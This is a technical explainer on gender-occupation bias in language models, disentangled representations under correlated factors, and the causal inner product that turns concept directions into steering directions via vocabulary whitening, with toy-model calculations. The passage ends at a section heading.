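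Most English job titles have no gender, so the question of whether gender and occupation are independent in the vocabulary applies to few words. For titles that come in pairs, such as "waiter" and "waitress", gender and occupation are independent if each word is counted once.

Researchers have also deliberately built populations in which gender and occupation are independent, including two 2018 test sets for programs that work out whom a pronoun refers to. WinoBias, by Zhao and colleagues, pairs sentences in which the pronoun fits the occupational stereotype with matching sentences in which it goes against it. Winogender, by Rudinger and colleagues, includes the paramedic sentence and changes only the pronoun between versions. If a program handles the versions of a sentence differently, the association must come from the program, because the test set contains none.

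### Gender and occupation in model outputs

More recent work measures the pronouns that models choose when nothing in the text settles the gender. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) lists the most likely pronoun for each occupation in ten open models, averaged over three runs. For the eleven occupations from accountant to cashier, the counts are:

| Model | he | she | they | Exceptions to the usual pronoun |
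|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 9 | 1 | 1 | cashier (she), broker (they) |
| Llama 70B | 0 | 1 | 10 | cashier (she) |
| OLMo 1B | 11 | 0 | 0 | |
| OLMo 7B | 1 | 10 | 0 | carpenter (he) |
| OLMo 13B | 10 | 0 | 1 | cashier (they) |
| OLMo 32B | 11 | 0 | 0 | |
| Qwen 7B | 11 | 0 | 0 | |
| Qwen 70B | 10 | 1 | 0 | cashier (she) |
| Gemma 9B | 11 | 0 | 0 | |
| Gemma 27B | 11 | 0 | 0 | |

The default pronoun varies more between models than between occupations. OLMo 7B prefers "she" even for an architect or a broker, while the smaller and larger OLMo models prefer "he". Exceptions to a model's default follow gender stereotypes. Models use "she" for cashiers more often than they do by default, and carpenter is the only occupation for which OLMo 7B prefers "he".

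Five of the ten models choose "he" every time, but this does not show that gender and occupation are independent in them. A table of this kind can reveal dependence but cannot rule it out, because it records only the most likely pronoun. A model that gives "he" a probability of 95 per cent for an accountant and 55 per cent for a cashier has the same entry for both, even though the odds ratio is about 16.

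*Exposing the Unsaid* (2026) goes in the opposite direction, from gender to occupation. Apertus-8B-Base, an open model, completed the sentence "After receiving their degree, [name] wants to become a" for female names such as Lisa and Barbara and male names such as Robert and Charles. Nursing and teaching were prominent among the continuations for female names, with "nurse" at 17.9 per cent of the selected probability. Male names had a separate branch beginning with "professional", which led to careers such as soccer player and musician. "Lawyer" leaned female, 60.2 to 39.8 per cent, so not all of the model's associations follow familiar stereotypes. The percentages are rough because the branches for nurses, teachers and professionals are each based on between three and eight continuations. Names also suggest more than gender, such as a generation in the case of Barbara and Betty.

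The wording of a test also changes the result. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) compared pairs of prompts and found that models shifted towards "they" and away from "he" when the prompt made it obvious that gender was being tested. The effect on "she" varied between models. Pronoun rates measured with test prompts may therefore well differ from the rates in ordinary passages.

All of these measurements use text that leaves the gender open or gives only a name, so a model that follows the statistics of its training text may simply be predicting well. German articles and nouns, however, usually mark gender, as in "der Arzt" and "die Ärztin" for a male and a female doctor. *GRUFF* (2026), a German test, measures how far models attach a stereotyped pronoun to an occupation even when these signals contradict it. An association that overrides the grammar is an error in German, whatever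 the share of women in the profession.

### Learning separate factors from correlated data

If gender and occupation are correlated in nearly all text, a model might never learn to represent them separately. Image researchers have studied this problem in a controlled form. They aim for a disentangled representation, in which a program compresses each image into a few numbers and each number tracks one factor, such as an object's size or colour. In this literature, "entangled" means that one number mixes several factors, which differs from its meaning in discussions of steering.

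Many of the standard methods push the numbers towards statistical independence. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, explain what goes wrong with the example of foot length and body height. People can imagine either changing alone, but tall people tend to have long feet. Let F and H be the two measurements, rescaled to have the same variance. Then

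Cov(F + H, F − H) = Var(F) − Var(H) = 0.

The sum and the difference are uncorrelated, however strongly F and H are correlated, and they are also independent if F and H follow a joint normal distribution. A program that searches for independent numbers will therefore choose "overall size" and "disproportion", which each mix the two factors, over foot length and height themselves.

*Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) shows that independent parts of a representation cannot encode correlated factors, even with full supervision. If one part determines F, another determines H, and the two parts are independent, then F and H must be independent too. The paper proposes conditional independence instead, which allows the parts to be as correlated as the factors are.

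Träuble and colleagues also measured the effect by training 2,880 variational autoencoders, programs that compress images and rebuild them, on artificial images in which one pair of factors was correlated. On Shapes3D, a set of rendered objects, they correlated the size of the object with the viewing angle. Their score for how hard the two factors are to tell apart in the representation was 0.38 under the strongest correlation, against 0.09 for a typical uncorrelated pair. The score fell to 0.26 and then 0.13 as the correlation weakened, and to 0.08 when there was no correlation. On the other two image sets, the strongest correlation had a much smaller effect (0.17 against 0.13, and 0.20 against 0.16), so the effect depends heavily on the factors and the images.

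A little information about the factors fixed much of this. With 100 labelled images, the score on Shapes3D fell from 0.38 to 0.17, and 10,000 labels lowered it only to 0.15. Training on pairs of images that differed in a single factor worked better and often gave perfect scores, even though the factors were still correlated across the pairs. Like the words "king" and "queen", these pairs isolate a factor directly, which a large amount of correlated data without labels could not do.

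The argument against independence applies only partly to language models. Unlike a variational autoencoder, which is built to favor independent latent variables, the softmax rule would not push a language model to replace gender and occupation with their sum and difference.

### Measuring factorised support

Roth and colleagues replaced the demand for independence with a demand for factorised support. *Desiderata for Representation Learning* (Wang and Jordan, 2024) gives an example of why this helps. A factor Z₁ ranges from 1 to 2 and a factor Z₂ ranges from 0 to 2, with every combination possible. If the sum Z₁ + Z₂ is 4, both factors must equal 2, so the difference must be 0. If the sum is 1, the difference must be 1. The criterion rejects the sum and difference as a pair because the possible values of one depend on the other. This works only because the factors are bounded. Under a normal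 distribution, which is unbounded, every combination of sum and difference is possible, so both the original factors and the sum and difference pass.

Wang and Jordan measure this with an independence-of-support score. They rescale each number to run from 0 to 1, so that factorised support would fill a box. They then scatter random points over the box, measure the squared distance from each to the nearest actual case, and take the largest result, so a big empty region gives a high score. For shape, scale and orientation in dSprites, a set of simple drawn figures, the score was 0.13. In a subset where the three factors were highly correlated, it was 0.14. These scores are above zero because a finite set of cases always leaves gaps. For three numbers that had low correlations but each mixed the factors, the score was 0.27. This illustration uses only one dataset, but the two criteria disagree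 in it, because correlation would have ranked the mixed numbers above the highly correlated factors.

The theorem behind the score says when correlated factors must have factorised support. Wang and Jordan call a representation disentangled if its factors do not cause one another, though an unobserved common cause C may affect them all. Then

P(Z₁ | Z₂) = Σ_c P(Z₁ | C=c) × P(C=c | Z₂).

If every value of Z₁ that ever occurs remains possible whatever the value of C, then each P(Z₁ | C=c) is positive. The sum is therefore positive for every value of Z₂ that occurs, so every combination of these values is possible. This assumption about C, called positivity, can fail. For instance, detailed genetic information may rule out some skin colours.

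Causally disentangled concepts have factorised support, but concepts with factorised support may still be causally linked. In the invented society, gender influences the choice of job, so gender and occupation are not causally disentangled. Their support is still factorised, because both men and women work as nurses and in other jobs. A test for factorised support can reveal a causal link only if the link makes some combination impossible. In Wang and Jordan's example, an animal that is a rabbit cannot have the sea as its background.

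Roth and colleagues tested a training penalty based on the same distance in more than 20,000 models, with up to 14 patterns of correlation, and reported improvements of up to 61 per cent in a standard measure of disentanglement. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) reports consistent results for a training method that requires only that recombined factors produce valid images. Its disentanglement score on Shapes3D was about 0.80 with one, two or three correlated pairs of factors and 0.84 without correlation, a difference well within the variation between its three training runs.

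*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) goes further and makes free combination part of the definition of a concept. Its examples are hair length and gender, which are distinct but usually dependent, and altitude and temperature, where a heated room on a mountain breaks the usual pattern. The paper requires that all combinations of the factors be possible, and that a small change in one factor move the image in a direction orthogonal to the effect of a small change in any other. Under these conditions and some technical smoothness assumptions, it proves that unlabeled data determine the factors even when they are dependent, except for their order and the scale, possibly uneven, on which each is measured.

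Their experiments used artificial data with three, six and nine factors. Across 720 trained models, the constraint on directions greatly improved recovery of the factors, and recovery was about as good for dependent factors as for independent ones. These results support the theorem for data built to meet its conditions. The experiments did not test whether the concepts in a body of text satisfy the condition on directions.

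### How rare a combination can be

One example shows that a combination is possible, but its absence from any number of texts doesn't show that it is impossible. For single words in a language model, even very rare combinations can be shown to be possible, because the softmax rule gives every word in the vocabulary a positive probability in every context. The model's distribution over next words therefore has factorised support for two concepts exactly when the vocabulary has a word for each combination. Searching the vocabulary is enough to check this, and the probability of "reine" in an English context can be read from the model even if it is one in a billion.

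A sample of text can miss a combination that does occur. If a combination has probability p, the chance of missing it in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, so a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once requires about 3/p cases. Female managers make up 5.18 per cent of mentions in the web news, so 57 mentions are enough. A combination that occurs once in 10,000 cases requires about 30,000. If 30,000 cases contain no example, we can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the probability is below about one in 10,000.

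Errors in the labels limit what counts can show, even with more text. Suppose that in some corpus 0.5 per cent of the nurses are men, and that the program that labels gender is wrong 1 per cent of the time. It will mislabel about 1 per cent of all nurses as men and correctly identify just under 0.5 per cent as men, so about two thirds of the apparent male nurses will be mistakes. Once a combination is rarer than the labelling errors, counts stop being evidence that it exists, and someone has to read the examples. Wang and Jordan's score has a related weakness, since it depends on the maximum and minimum and a few stray cases can change it. They suggest using percentiles instead.

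The number of combinations also grows quickly with the number of concepts. If the 27 concepts that Park and colleagues studied were all binary and could all combine freely, they would have 2²⁷, or about 134 million, joint combinations. They form only 351 pairs, with four combinations each, or 1,404 in total. Roth and colleagues restrict their penalty to pairs because a dataset of realistic size can reasonably contain every pairwise combination but can never contain every joint one.

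When a combination of features never appears in the training data, a learner may have no evidence for telling those features apart. Wang and Jordan consider one feature that determines a label and another that merely accompanies it. If the two always occur together, Wang and Jordan's method for finding the features that matter selects neither.

Träuble and colleagues found a more encouraging result in one of their models, which was trained on images where object size and viewing angle were strongly correlated and had not learned to separate the two. It could still reconstruct six images whose combinations of size and angle had numerically zero probability in its training data. The codes for these images also fell where an extension of the pattern from the training images would have put them. This was a visual inspection of selected models trained on simple rendered scenes, so it does not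 indicate how often a learner would succeed with combinations missing from text.

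## The causal inner product: making separable concepts orthogonal

Causal separability and statistical independence are properties of words and texts, whereas a model stores vectors. Researchers usually compare two concepts inside a model by the cosine of the angle between their directions, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. In a softmax model, training does not determine this cosine, so a cosine of 0 does not necessarily show that the model represents the concepts separately.

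### Why training leaves the angles open

Park and colleagues demonstrate this with a change of coordinates. Take any invertible matrix A and any vector β, and replace

γ(y) by Aγ(y) + β, and λ(x) by A⁻ᵀλ(x),

where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse of A, transposed. The score of the word y becomes

(A⁻ᵀλ(x))ᵀ(Aγ(y) + β) = λ(x)ᵀγ(y) + λ(x)ᵀA⁻¹β.

The first term is the old score. The second is the same for every word, so it multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which the softmax divides out. Every next-word probability therefore stays the same in every context. The training objective depends on the vectors only through these probabilities, so it has the same value for both versions of the model.

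In the toy model with four words, let A have the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), and let β be zero.

| | Original | Transformed |
|---|---|---|
| γ(king) | (−1, 2) | (1, 2) |
| γ(queen) | (1, 2) | (3, 2) |
| γ(man) | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| γ(woman) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| λ(x) for "She sat on the throne, the" | (0.5, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Concept direction of gender | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Concept direction of royalty | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
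| Cosine between the two directions | 0 | 0.71 |

"Queen" still scores 2.5 and "king" 1.5, but the angle between the gender and royalty directions has changed from 90 to 45 degrees. Other choices of A can make the cosine of this angle any value strictly between −1 and 1.

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) prove in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* that the freedom goes no further than this if the model's vocabulary is varied enough. Two models that make the same predictions agree on the log-odds between any two words, which are dot products of a context embedding with a difference of word vectors. If there are as many word pairs as dimensions, and their differences are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others), the resulting linear equations have one solution. It expresses each context embedding of one model as a fixed matrix times the other model's embedding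 of the same context. The proof requires at least one more word than there are dimensions, and LLaMA-2 easily meets this requirement with 32,000 tokens for 4,096 dimensions.

Some properties stay the same under the change of coordinates. A linear map keeps parallel vectors parallel, so if the steps from "king" to "queen" and from "man" to "woman" are parallel in one version, they are parallel in all of them. The product λ(x)ᵀγ̄_W, which gives the log-odds within a pair, is also unchanged, because A and A⁻ᵀ cancel. However, *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) shows that if the vectors do not span the whole space, steps that are parallel in one model may not be parallel in an equivalent one. Some components of the vectors then never affect a prediction, and the equivalent model can distort them arbitrarily.

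The same problem arises outside language modelling. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (2024) showed that learned embeddings can have arbitrary cosines even when their dot products are unique. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) replies that the training objective is at fault, and that the cosines are no longer arbitrary if training constrains all vectors to unit length. A language model's softmax rule does not impose this constraint. An optimiser might still favour some of the equivalent representations, and Park and colleagues suspect an effect of this kind in LLaMA-2, but cosines would then be meaningful only for training procedures that produce this preference. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) recommends relying on quantities that are the same in all equivalent representations.

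### The definition

Park and colleagues instead choose the inner product to suit the concepts. They call an inner product ⟨·,·⟩_C on the differences between word vectors a causal inner product if

⟨γ̄_W, γ̄_Z⟩_C = 0

for every pair of causally separable concepts W and Z. They use differences because β shifts all word vectors by the same amount and so drops out of any difference.

A causal inner product is defined as one that makes causally separable concepts orthogonal, so no experiment could find two such concepts at another angle under it. Experiments can test whether a particular inner product, calculated in some other way, meets this definition.

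A causal inner product may also not exist. Under any inner product, a space with d dimensions has room for at most d mutually orthogonal directions. The toy model has two dimensions, and gender and royalty fill them. If it also had a direction for capitalisation, separable from both, no causal inner product could exist. For LLaMA-2 the limit is 4,096 mutually separable concepts, and nobody has counted how many its vocabulary supports.

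*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) derives an orthogonality result from assumptions about how concepts generate text. The result holds if every combination of concept values has positive probability (factorised support), the model reproduces the relevant true probabilities, and the two concepts are separated in a graph of the relations among concepts. Then the change in a word vector when one concept flips is orthogonal to the change in a context embedding when the context settles the other concept. Because this theorem compares a word vector with a context embedding, it does not determine the angle between two concept directions. Its closest counterpart in Park and colleagues' theory is a lemma that also needs no choice of inner product.

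### From concept directions to steering directions

The lemma links the steering direction of a concept W to the concept directions of W and of any separable concept Z:

λ̄_Wᵀγ̄_W > 0 and λ̄_Wᵀγ̄_Z = 0.

To see why, let W be gender and Z language, and let λ₀ and λ₁ be the context embeddings of the earlier prompts about a male and a female monarch. The second context makes a female word more likely, so the change in the log-odds of "queen" against "king", α(λ₁ − λ₀)ᵀγ̄_W, must be positive. It must leave the probability of French among the male words unchanged, so the change in the log-odds of "roi" against "king", α(λ₁ − λ₀)ᵀγ̄_Z, must be zero. The lemma follows because λ₁ − λ₀ points along the steering direction by definition.

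The lemma also has a converse. The concept directions determine the steering direction λ̄_W up to its length if there are d − 1 other concepts, each separable from W, whose directions form a basis together with γ̄_W. The d − 1 equations λ̄_Wᵀγ̄_Z = 0 restrict λ̄_W to a line, and the condition λ̄_Wᵀγ̄_W > 0 selects one half of it.

This is where a causal inner product becomes useful. Write it as ⟨u, v⟩_C = uᵀMv, with M a symmetric matrix that gives every non-zero vector a positive length. The vector Mγ̄_W then meets both conditions of the lemma:

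(Mγ̄_W)ᵀγ̄_W = ⟨γ̄_W, γ̄_W⟩_C > 0 and (Mγ̄_W)ᵀγ̄_Z = ⟨γ̄_W, γ̄_Z⟩_C = 0.

By the converse, λ̄_W = Mγ̄_W, up to length. Multiplying by M turns each concept direction into the steering direction for the same concept. (Mathematicians call the correspondence between vectors and linear functions that an inner product sets up a Riesz isomorphism, and Park and colleagues state their theorem in these terms.)

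The transformed toy model shows why the conversion matters. Its concept direction for gender is (1, 0). Adding this vector to the context embedding raises the log-odds of "queen" against "king" by 2, but it also raises those of "king" against "man" by 2, making the text more royal as well as more female. The causal inner product for this model has an M with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2), which converts (1, 0) into (1, −1). Adding (1, −1) instead raises the log-odds of "queen" against "king" by 2 and leaves those of "king" against "man" unchanged.

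One can also build M into the coordinates by multiplying every word vector by M^½, the symmetric matrix whose square is M, and every context embedding by M^(−½), the inverse of M^½. The predictions stay the same, the ordinary dot product becomes the causal inner product, and each concept's concept direction and steering direction become the same vector.

### Estimating the inner product from the vocabulary

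All of this requires knowing M. One could estimate the directions of thousands of concepts and solve for an M that makes the separable ones orthogonal, but Park and colleagues consider this infeasible because it needs too many concepts and each direction is hard to estimate. They use the vocabulary to find M instead.

The shortcut uses the word projection of y on a concept W, which is λ̄_Wᵀγ(y) and also equals ⟨γ̄_W, γ(y)⟩_C. Park and colleagues assume that the word projections on separable concepts are independent across the vocabulary, though not in natural text. The proof needs only the weaker condition that they are uncorrelated across the vocabulary.

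The estimate of M depends on how concepts are distributed over the words of a vocabulary, which introduces a statistical assumption into a causal theory. The definitions of separability and the causal inner product do not depend on this distribution, and neither does the conversion to steering directions.

The derivation starts by supposing that a causal inner product exists and that there are d mutually separable concepts whose directions form a basis. Scale each direction to length 1 under M, and put the d directions side by side as the columns of a matrix G. Because they have unit length and are orthogonal to one another,

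GᵀMG = I,

where I is the identity matrix, with 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. It follows that M⁻¹ = GGᵀ.

The d word projections of a word y form a list. Each concept's steering direction is M times its concept direction, so this list is GᵀMγ(y). The first equation gives GᵀM = G⁻¹, so the list is also G⁻¹γ(y). The word projections are therefore the coefficients needed to write the word's vector as a weighted sum of the concept directions.

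The assumption says that these amounts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary, so their covariance matrix is diagonal. Call it D⁻¹. Then

G⁻¹ Cov(γ) G⁻ᵀ = D⁻¹,

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the word vectors, each word counted once. Multiplying out gives Cov(γ) = GD⁻¹Gᵀ, and inverting both sides gives

Gᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ G = D.

The (i, j) entry of this matrix is the inner product of concept directions i and j with M = Cov(γ)⁻¹. The off-diagonal entries are all zero, so the inverse covariance makes all d concepts orthogonal. One can compute it from the model's word vectors without specifying any concepts. Using it amounts to whitening the vocabulary, that is, changing coordinates so that the word vectors have identity covariance.

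The transformed toy model bears this out. Its four word vectors have a covariance matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), whose inverse has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). That is exactly the M that converted the gender direction correctly. The reason is general. If the word vectors change by A, their covariance becomes A Cov(γ) Aᵀ, and

(Aγ̄_W)ᵀ (A Cov(γ) Aᵀ)⁻¹ (Aγ̄_Z) = γ̄_Wᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ̄_Z.

All equivalent versions of a model therefore give the same answer, which solves the problem of arbitrary angles.

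This cancellation would happen with any weighting of the words and does not depend on the assumption about separable concepts. In the earlier ten-word text, gender and royalty have a covariance of 0.6. If the word vectors are weighted by their frequency in this text, the same method gives an inner product that is just as stable under changes of coordinates. But the directions for gender and royalty then have a cosine of −0.6, although the two concepts are still separable. The steering direction for gender in the original coordinates would be proportional to (1, −0.6), so adding it would make a text more female but also less royal. A covariance matrix gives a causal inner product only if the separable concepts are uncorrelated in the population used to compute it.

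### The free matrix D

The theorem leaves D undetermined. Each entry on its diagonal is 1 divided by the variance of the word projections on one concept, when that concept's direction has length 1 under the causal inner product. A symmetric matrix for LLaMA-2's 4,096 dimensions has 8,390,656 independent entries. Orthogonality among 4,096 concepts imposes 8,386,560 constraints, which leaves 4,096 numbers open, one length for each concept. Park and colleagues write that they have no principle for choosing among the possibilities. They set D to the identity matrix, which makes Cov(γ) = GGᵀ = M⁻¹ and gives the formula

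⟨γ̄, γ̄′⟩_C = γ̄ᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ̄′.

The choice scales length so that a unit step along any of the d concept directions matches the typical spread of the vocabulary along that concept. This is a convention, like expressing height and weight in standard deviations.

The convention does not affect the right angles among the d concepts, which follow from the theorem for any D. It changes the lengths of their steering directions but not where they point. Other angles do depend on it. Suppose a third direction is the sum of the directions for gender and royalty, as the step from "man" to "queen" is in the original toy model. The cosine between the sum and gender is 0.71 if the gender and royalty directions are equally long, and 0.32 if the royalty direction is three times as long. The size of the cosine between two concepts that are not separable, such as English⇒French and French⇒German, therefore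 depends partly on the choice of D.

The theorem still excludes most inner products. For example, the ordinary dot product is causal only if GᵀG is the identity matrix and the covariance fits the equation above for some D.

### Is the assumption plausible?

*A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* acknowledges that the independence it builds into its artificial distribution "likely never holds for a concept in practice". The method uses that assumption only to define a standard for measurement, whereas Park and colleagues need their assumption to hold at least approximately for a real model's vocabulary.

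Gender and language are probably not fully independent. French marks gender on many more words than English does, so French words probably spread more widely along the gender direction, with "ami" on one side and "amie" on the other where English has only "friend". Knowing that a word is French would then make a large gender projection more likely, whether male or female. But if the male and female forms balance, the average gender projection is the same in both languages and the covariance is zero. The proof needs only zero covariance, which is considerably easier to satisfy than the independence that the assumption states. The covariance would not be zero if one language had markedly more female words than the other, as in the small vocabulary that contains "wizard" but no word for a female wizard.

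Park and colleagues checked this on all 32,000 tokens of LLaMA-2. The tokens' projections on male⇒female and English⇒French were uncorrelated, while their projections on two concepts that are not separable, the change from "accept" to "accepts" and the change from "add" to "adding", were correlated. However, they computed the steering directions with the estimated inner product. The correlation between two sets of projections therefore equals the cosine between the two concept directions under that inner product, so this result adds no evidence beyond the measured angles.

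The relationship between gender and occupation is harder to assess. The assumption does not apply to male⇒female and doctor⇒nurse, which are not causally separable in single English words, so the theory gives no reason to expect their directions to be orthogonal. It does apply to gender and the choice between "actor" and "waiter". None of the 27 concepts that Park and colleagues tested is an occupation, so their experiments provide no direct evidence on this case.

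Drawing words uniformly from the vocabulary removes the effect of word frequency, but correlations in the training text can still affect the word vectors. For example, a model learns its vector for "nurse" from text in which nurses are mostly women. To make "nurse" likelier after "She works as a" than after "He works as a", the model has to give γ("nurse") a larger product with the change in the context embedding between the two prompts. If this change runs along the steering direction for gender, then "nurse" has a female word projection. If the association runs along some other direction, the projection can be zero. The theory does not determine which of these happens, so one has to measure it.

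Even if job titles do carry such an association, it may barely affect the covariance over the whole vocabulary. Suppose that 100 of the 32,000 tokens are job titles, and that their projections on gender and on some occupational concept are perfectly correlated. Suppose also that the two projections are uncorrelated among all other tokens, and that each has the same spread there as among the titles. The correlation over the vocabulary is then 100/32,000, or about 0.003, so the assumption would hold almost exactly despite the perfect correlation among job titles.

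### The remaining premises

The theorem requires d mutually separable concepts whose directions form a basis, and d is 4,096 for LLaMA-2. Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts, many of which are not separable from one another, since ten concern verb forms and four concern pairs of languages. The proof requires only that each pair of concepts be separable. If every combination of values had to exist as a word, 15 binary concepts would require 32,768 words, more than LLaMA-2 has.

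The theorem also assumes that the steps for all pairs of a concept are exactly parallel, which is only approximately true of real word vectors. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, point out that a single pair can also represent more than one concept. The step from "king" to "queen" could be a change of gender, a change from words with k to words with q, or a move to the next card in a deck. Averaging over many pairs helps, because a pair like "man" and "woman" shares only the change of gender. It helps less for concepts with few pairs, and Park and colleagues had only four for the step from a pronoun to its possessive ("he" to "his").

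A single inner product for all contexts may be too simple. Park, Nief and colleagues argue that the geometry of a softmax model varies with the context, and that its natural local measure is Cov[γ|λ], the covariance of the word vectors weighted by the probabilities that the model gives them in that context. The uniform covariance Cov(γ) is the special case of a context embedding of zero, which makes every word equally likely. In a real context the weights can be very uneven. If the model gives probability only to "father" and "uncle", the weighted covariance contains no variation between male and female, and one cannot invert it to find a step towards "mother". Park, Nief and colleagues therefore add a small multiple of the identity matrix to make it invertible. Their method also aims to keep the probability of a neutral word such as "friend" fixed during steering. A steering direction derived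 from the causal inner product does not do this, though it does keep the log-odds between "king" and "roi" fixed in every context if the premises hold.

The theory covers only the last layer, as Lee and colleagues emphasise. Nguyen and Leng nevertheless allow the whitening matrix, computed from the word vectors, to be applied to activations from any layer. They treat it as one of two possible geometries, alongside the ordinary dot product. For the earlier layers, the choice between the two has to be based on experiments.

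## What orthogonality does and does not imply about correlations

Park and colleagues compute their inner product from the covariance of the word vectors, so every angle it gives corresponds to a correlation across the vocabulary. That correlation need not hold in running text, and it is not always between the two concepts themselves.

### The covariance identity

Write Σ for Cov(γ), the covariance matrix of the word vectors with each word counted once. For two fixed vectors u and v, the covariance between the numbers uᵀγ and vᵀγ across the vocabulary is uᵀΣv. The word projection on a concept W is λ̄_Wᵀγ, and Park and colleagues set λ̄_W = Σ⁻¹γ̄_W. Therefore

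Cov(λ̄_Wᵀγ, λ̄_Zᵀγ) = λ̄_WᵀΣλ̄_Z = γ̄_WᵀΣ⁻¹ΣΣ⁻¹γ̄_Z = γ̄_WᵀΣ⁻¹γ̄_Z.

The left side is the covariance between the word projections on W and Z, and the right side is the estimated inner product of the two concept directions. When Z and W are the same concept, the variance of the projections equals the squared length of the direction. The cosine between two concept directions therefore equals the correlation between the two sets of word projections.

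The inner product also measures a side effect of steering. Since Σ⁻¹γ̄_W is λ̄_W, the inner product equals λ̄_Wᵀγ̄_Z. Adding λ̄_W to a context embedding changes the log-odds between the two values of Z by this amount (for a pair with step length 1). So a right angle between the directions, zero correlation between the projections and the absence of this side effect are equivalent, provided that all three use the same Σ.

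The identity holds for any two vectors, even random ones that don't represent concepts, so the projections of the LLaMA-2 tokens gave no evidence beyond the measured angles. A separate check that separable concepts have uncorrelated projections would need steering directions from another source, such as matched pairs of prompts.

Near-orthogonality can also arise in high-dimensional spaces after whitening, as Marinov and colleagues caution. In a whitened space of 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 1/√4096, or 0.016. Two concept directions could therefore be nearly orthogonal because their estimates are mostly noise. For this reason, Marinov and colleagues look at which pairs of concepts depart from orthogonality and whether those pairs have something in common.

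### A model with four words

The invented toy model, in its transformed version, shows how the different measures come apart. To keep the numbers small, centre its word vectors on zero and halve them. Every word vector is then

γ = w·a + z·b,

where a = (1, 0) is the concept direction of gender and b = (1, 1) that of royalty. The number w is ½ for female words and −½ for male ones, and z is ½ for royal words and −½ for the others. The covariance matrix Σ has rows (0.5, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.25), and its inverse has rows (4, −4) and (−4, 8). The steering directions are therefore (4, −4) for gender and (0, 4) for royalty.

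| Word | γ | Dot product with a | Dot product with b | Word projection on gender | Word projection on royalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | (−1, −0.5) | −1 | −1.5 | −2 | −2 |
| woman | (0, −0.5) | 0 | −0.5 | 2 | −2 |
| king | (0, 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 | −2 | 2 |
| queen | (1, 0.5) | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |

The plain dot product with the gender direction mixes some royalty into gender, so "woman" and "king" get the same value. Across the four words, the dot products with a and b have a correlation of 0.95, while the ordinary cosine between a and b is 0.71. The word projections are 4w and 4z, so they recover gender and royalty exactly. Their correlation is 0, and so is the cosine between a and b under Σ⁻¹.

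For directions u and v, the correlation between plain dot products comes from uᵀΣv, the ordinary cosine from uᵀv, and the correlation between word projections from uᵀΣ⁻¹v. These three quantities are equal when Σ is the identity matrix, but not in general.

Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, separately measured the correlations between projections and the cosines between directions in Google's open Gemma-3 models. They used the input embeddings to find directions for 28 scales, such as kind–cruel and foolish–wise, from ten pairs of antonyms each. They compared the results with a survey in which people rated 301 words on the same scales. Scales that were correlated in people's ratings tended to be correlated in the model's projections too. The two sets of correlations had a correlation of 0.82 when the projections were taken over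 the survey words and 0.73 when they were taken over the whole vocabulary. Because correlations between projections might come from the particular words and not from the directions, Kozlowski and colleagues also compared the cosines between directions with the survey correlations, and found a correlation of 0.76.

Their check no longer depends on the choice of words, but it still depends on the coordinates. Using uᵀΣ⁻¹v avoids that, although its value still depends on how Σ weights the words.

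### Counting words as often as they occur

Take the earlier invented text with four queens, four men, one king and one woman. Over these ten words the word projections 4w and 4z have a correlation of 0.6, whereas over the vocabulary it was 0. The vectors a and b are still orthogonal under Σ⁻¹. In general, if Σ_t is the covariance matrix of the word vectors weighted by their frequency in a text, the covariance of the projections in that text is

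γ̄_WᵀΣ⁻¹Σ_tΣ⁻¹γ̄_Z,

which can have any sign when γ̄_WᵀΣ⁻¹γ̄_Z is zero. Orthogonality under the vocabulary-based inner product therefore does not imply that two concepts are uncorrelated in text.

As before, whitening with Σ_t instead gives a and b a cosine of −0.6, and the negative sign has a simple explanation. The steering direction for gender becomes Σ_t⁻¹a = (6.25, −10), and a word's projection on it is

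6.25 (w − 0.6z).

In this text, the best linear prediction of a word's gender from its royalty is w = 0.6z. The projection therefore measures only the part of gender that royalty does not predict. Steering with this direction raises the log-odds of "queen" against "king" by 6.25 and lowers those of "king" against "man" by 3.75. The drop in royalty overcompensates for female words in the text being mostly royal.

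Real vocabularies are far more uneven than this. Yokoi, Kurita and colleagues (2024), in *Zipfian Whitening*, report that "the" makes up about 5.9 per cent of the words in large English corpora, over a million times the share of "isotropy". They argue that averages over word vectors should be weighted by these frequencies, because each vector stands for every occurrence of its word. On a standard test of judging how similar two sentences are, GloVe vectors scored 46.2 unprocessed, 52.2 after whitening with equal weights and 66.9 after whitening with frequency weights. The scores for word2vec vectors were 57.0, 56.0 and 66.5.

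These results are not evidence for using frequency weights in a causal inner product. Yokoi and colleagues attribute their improvement to frequency-weighted centring, which removes more of the signal of common words, so that rare and informative words count for more in a sentence. Their tests do not involve separable concepts. When used for steering, frequency weights carry correlations from the text into the direction, as with the queens.

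The covariance identity also requires Σ to be a true covariance, computed after subtracting the average word vector. *Concepts Whisper* (2026) uses "covariance" for a matrix that omits this subtraction, as the paper notes. In the toy model, adding the same vector (1, 0.5) to every word amounts to coding male and common as 0, and female and royal as 1. This shift changes neither the softmax output nor the covariance, but without centring, the estimated cosine between gender and royalty goes from 0 to −0.5. The centred and uncentred versions agree when the mean vector is zero, or when at least one of the two concept directions is orthogonal to it under Σ⁻¹, so the error may be small in a particular model, but this has to be checked for each one.

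### What the entries measure when concepts are correlated

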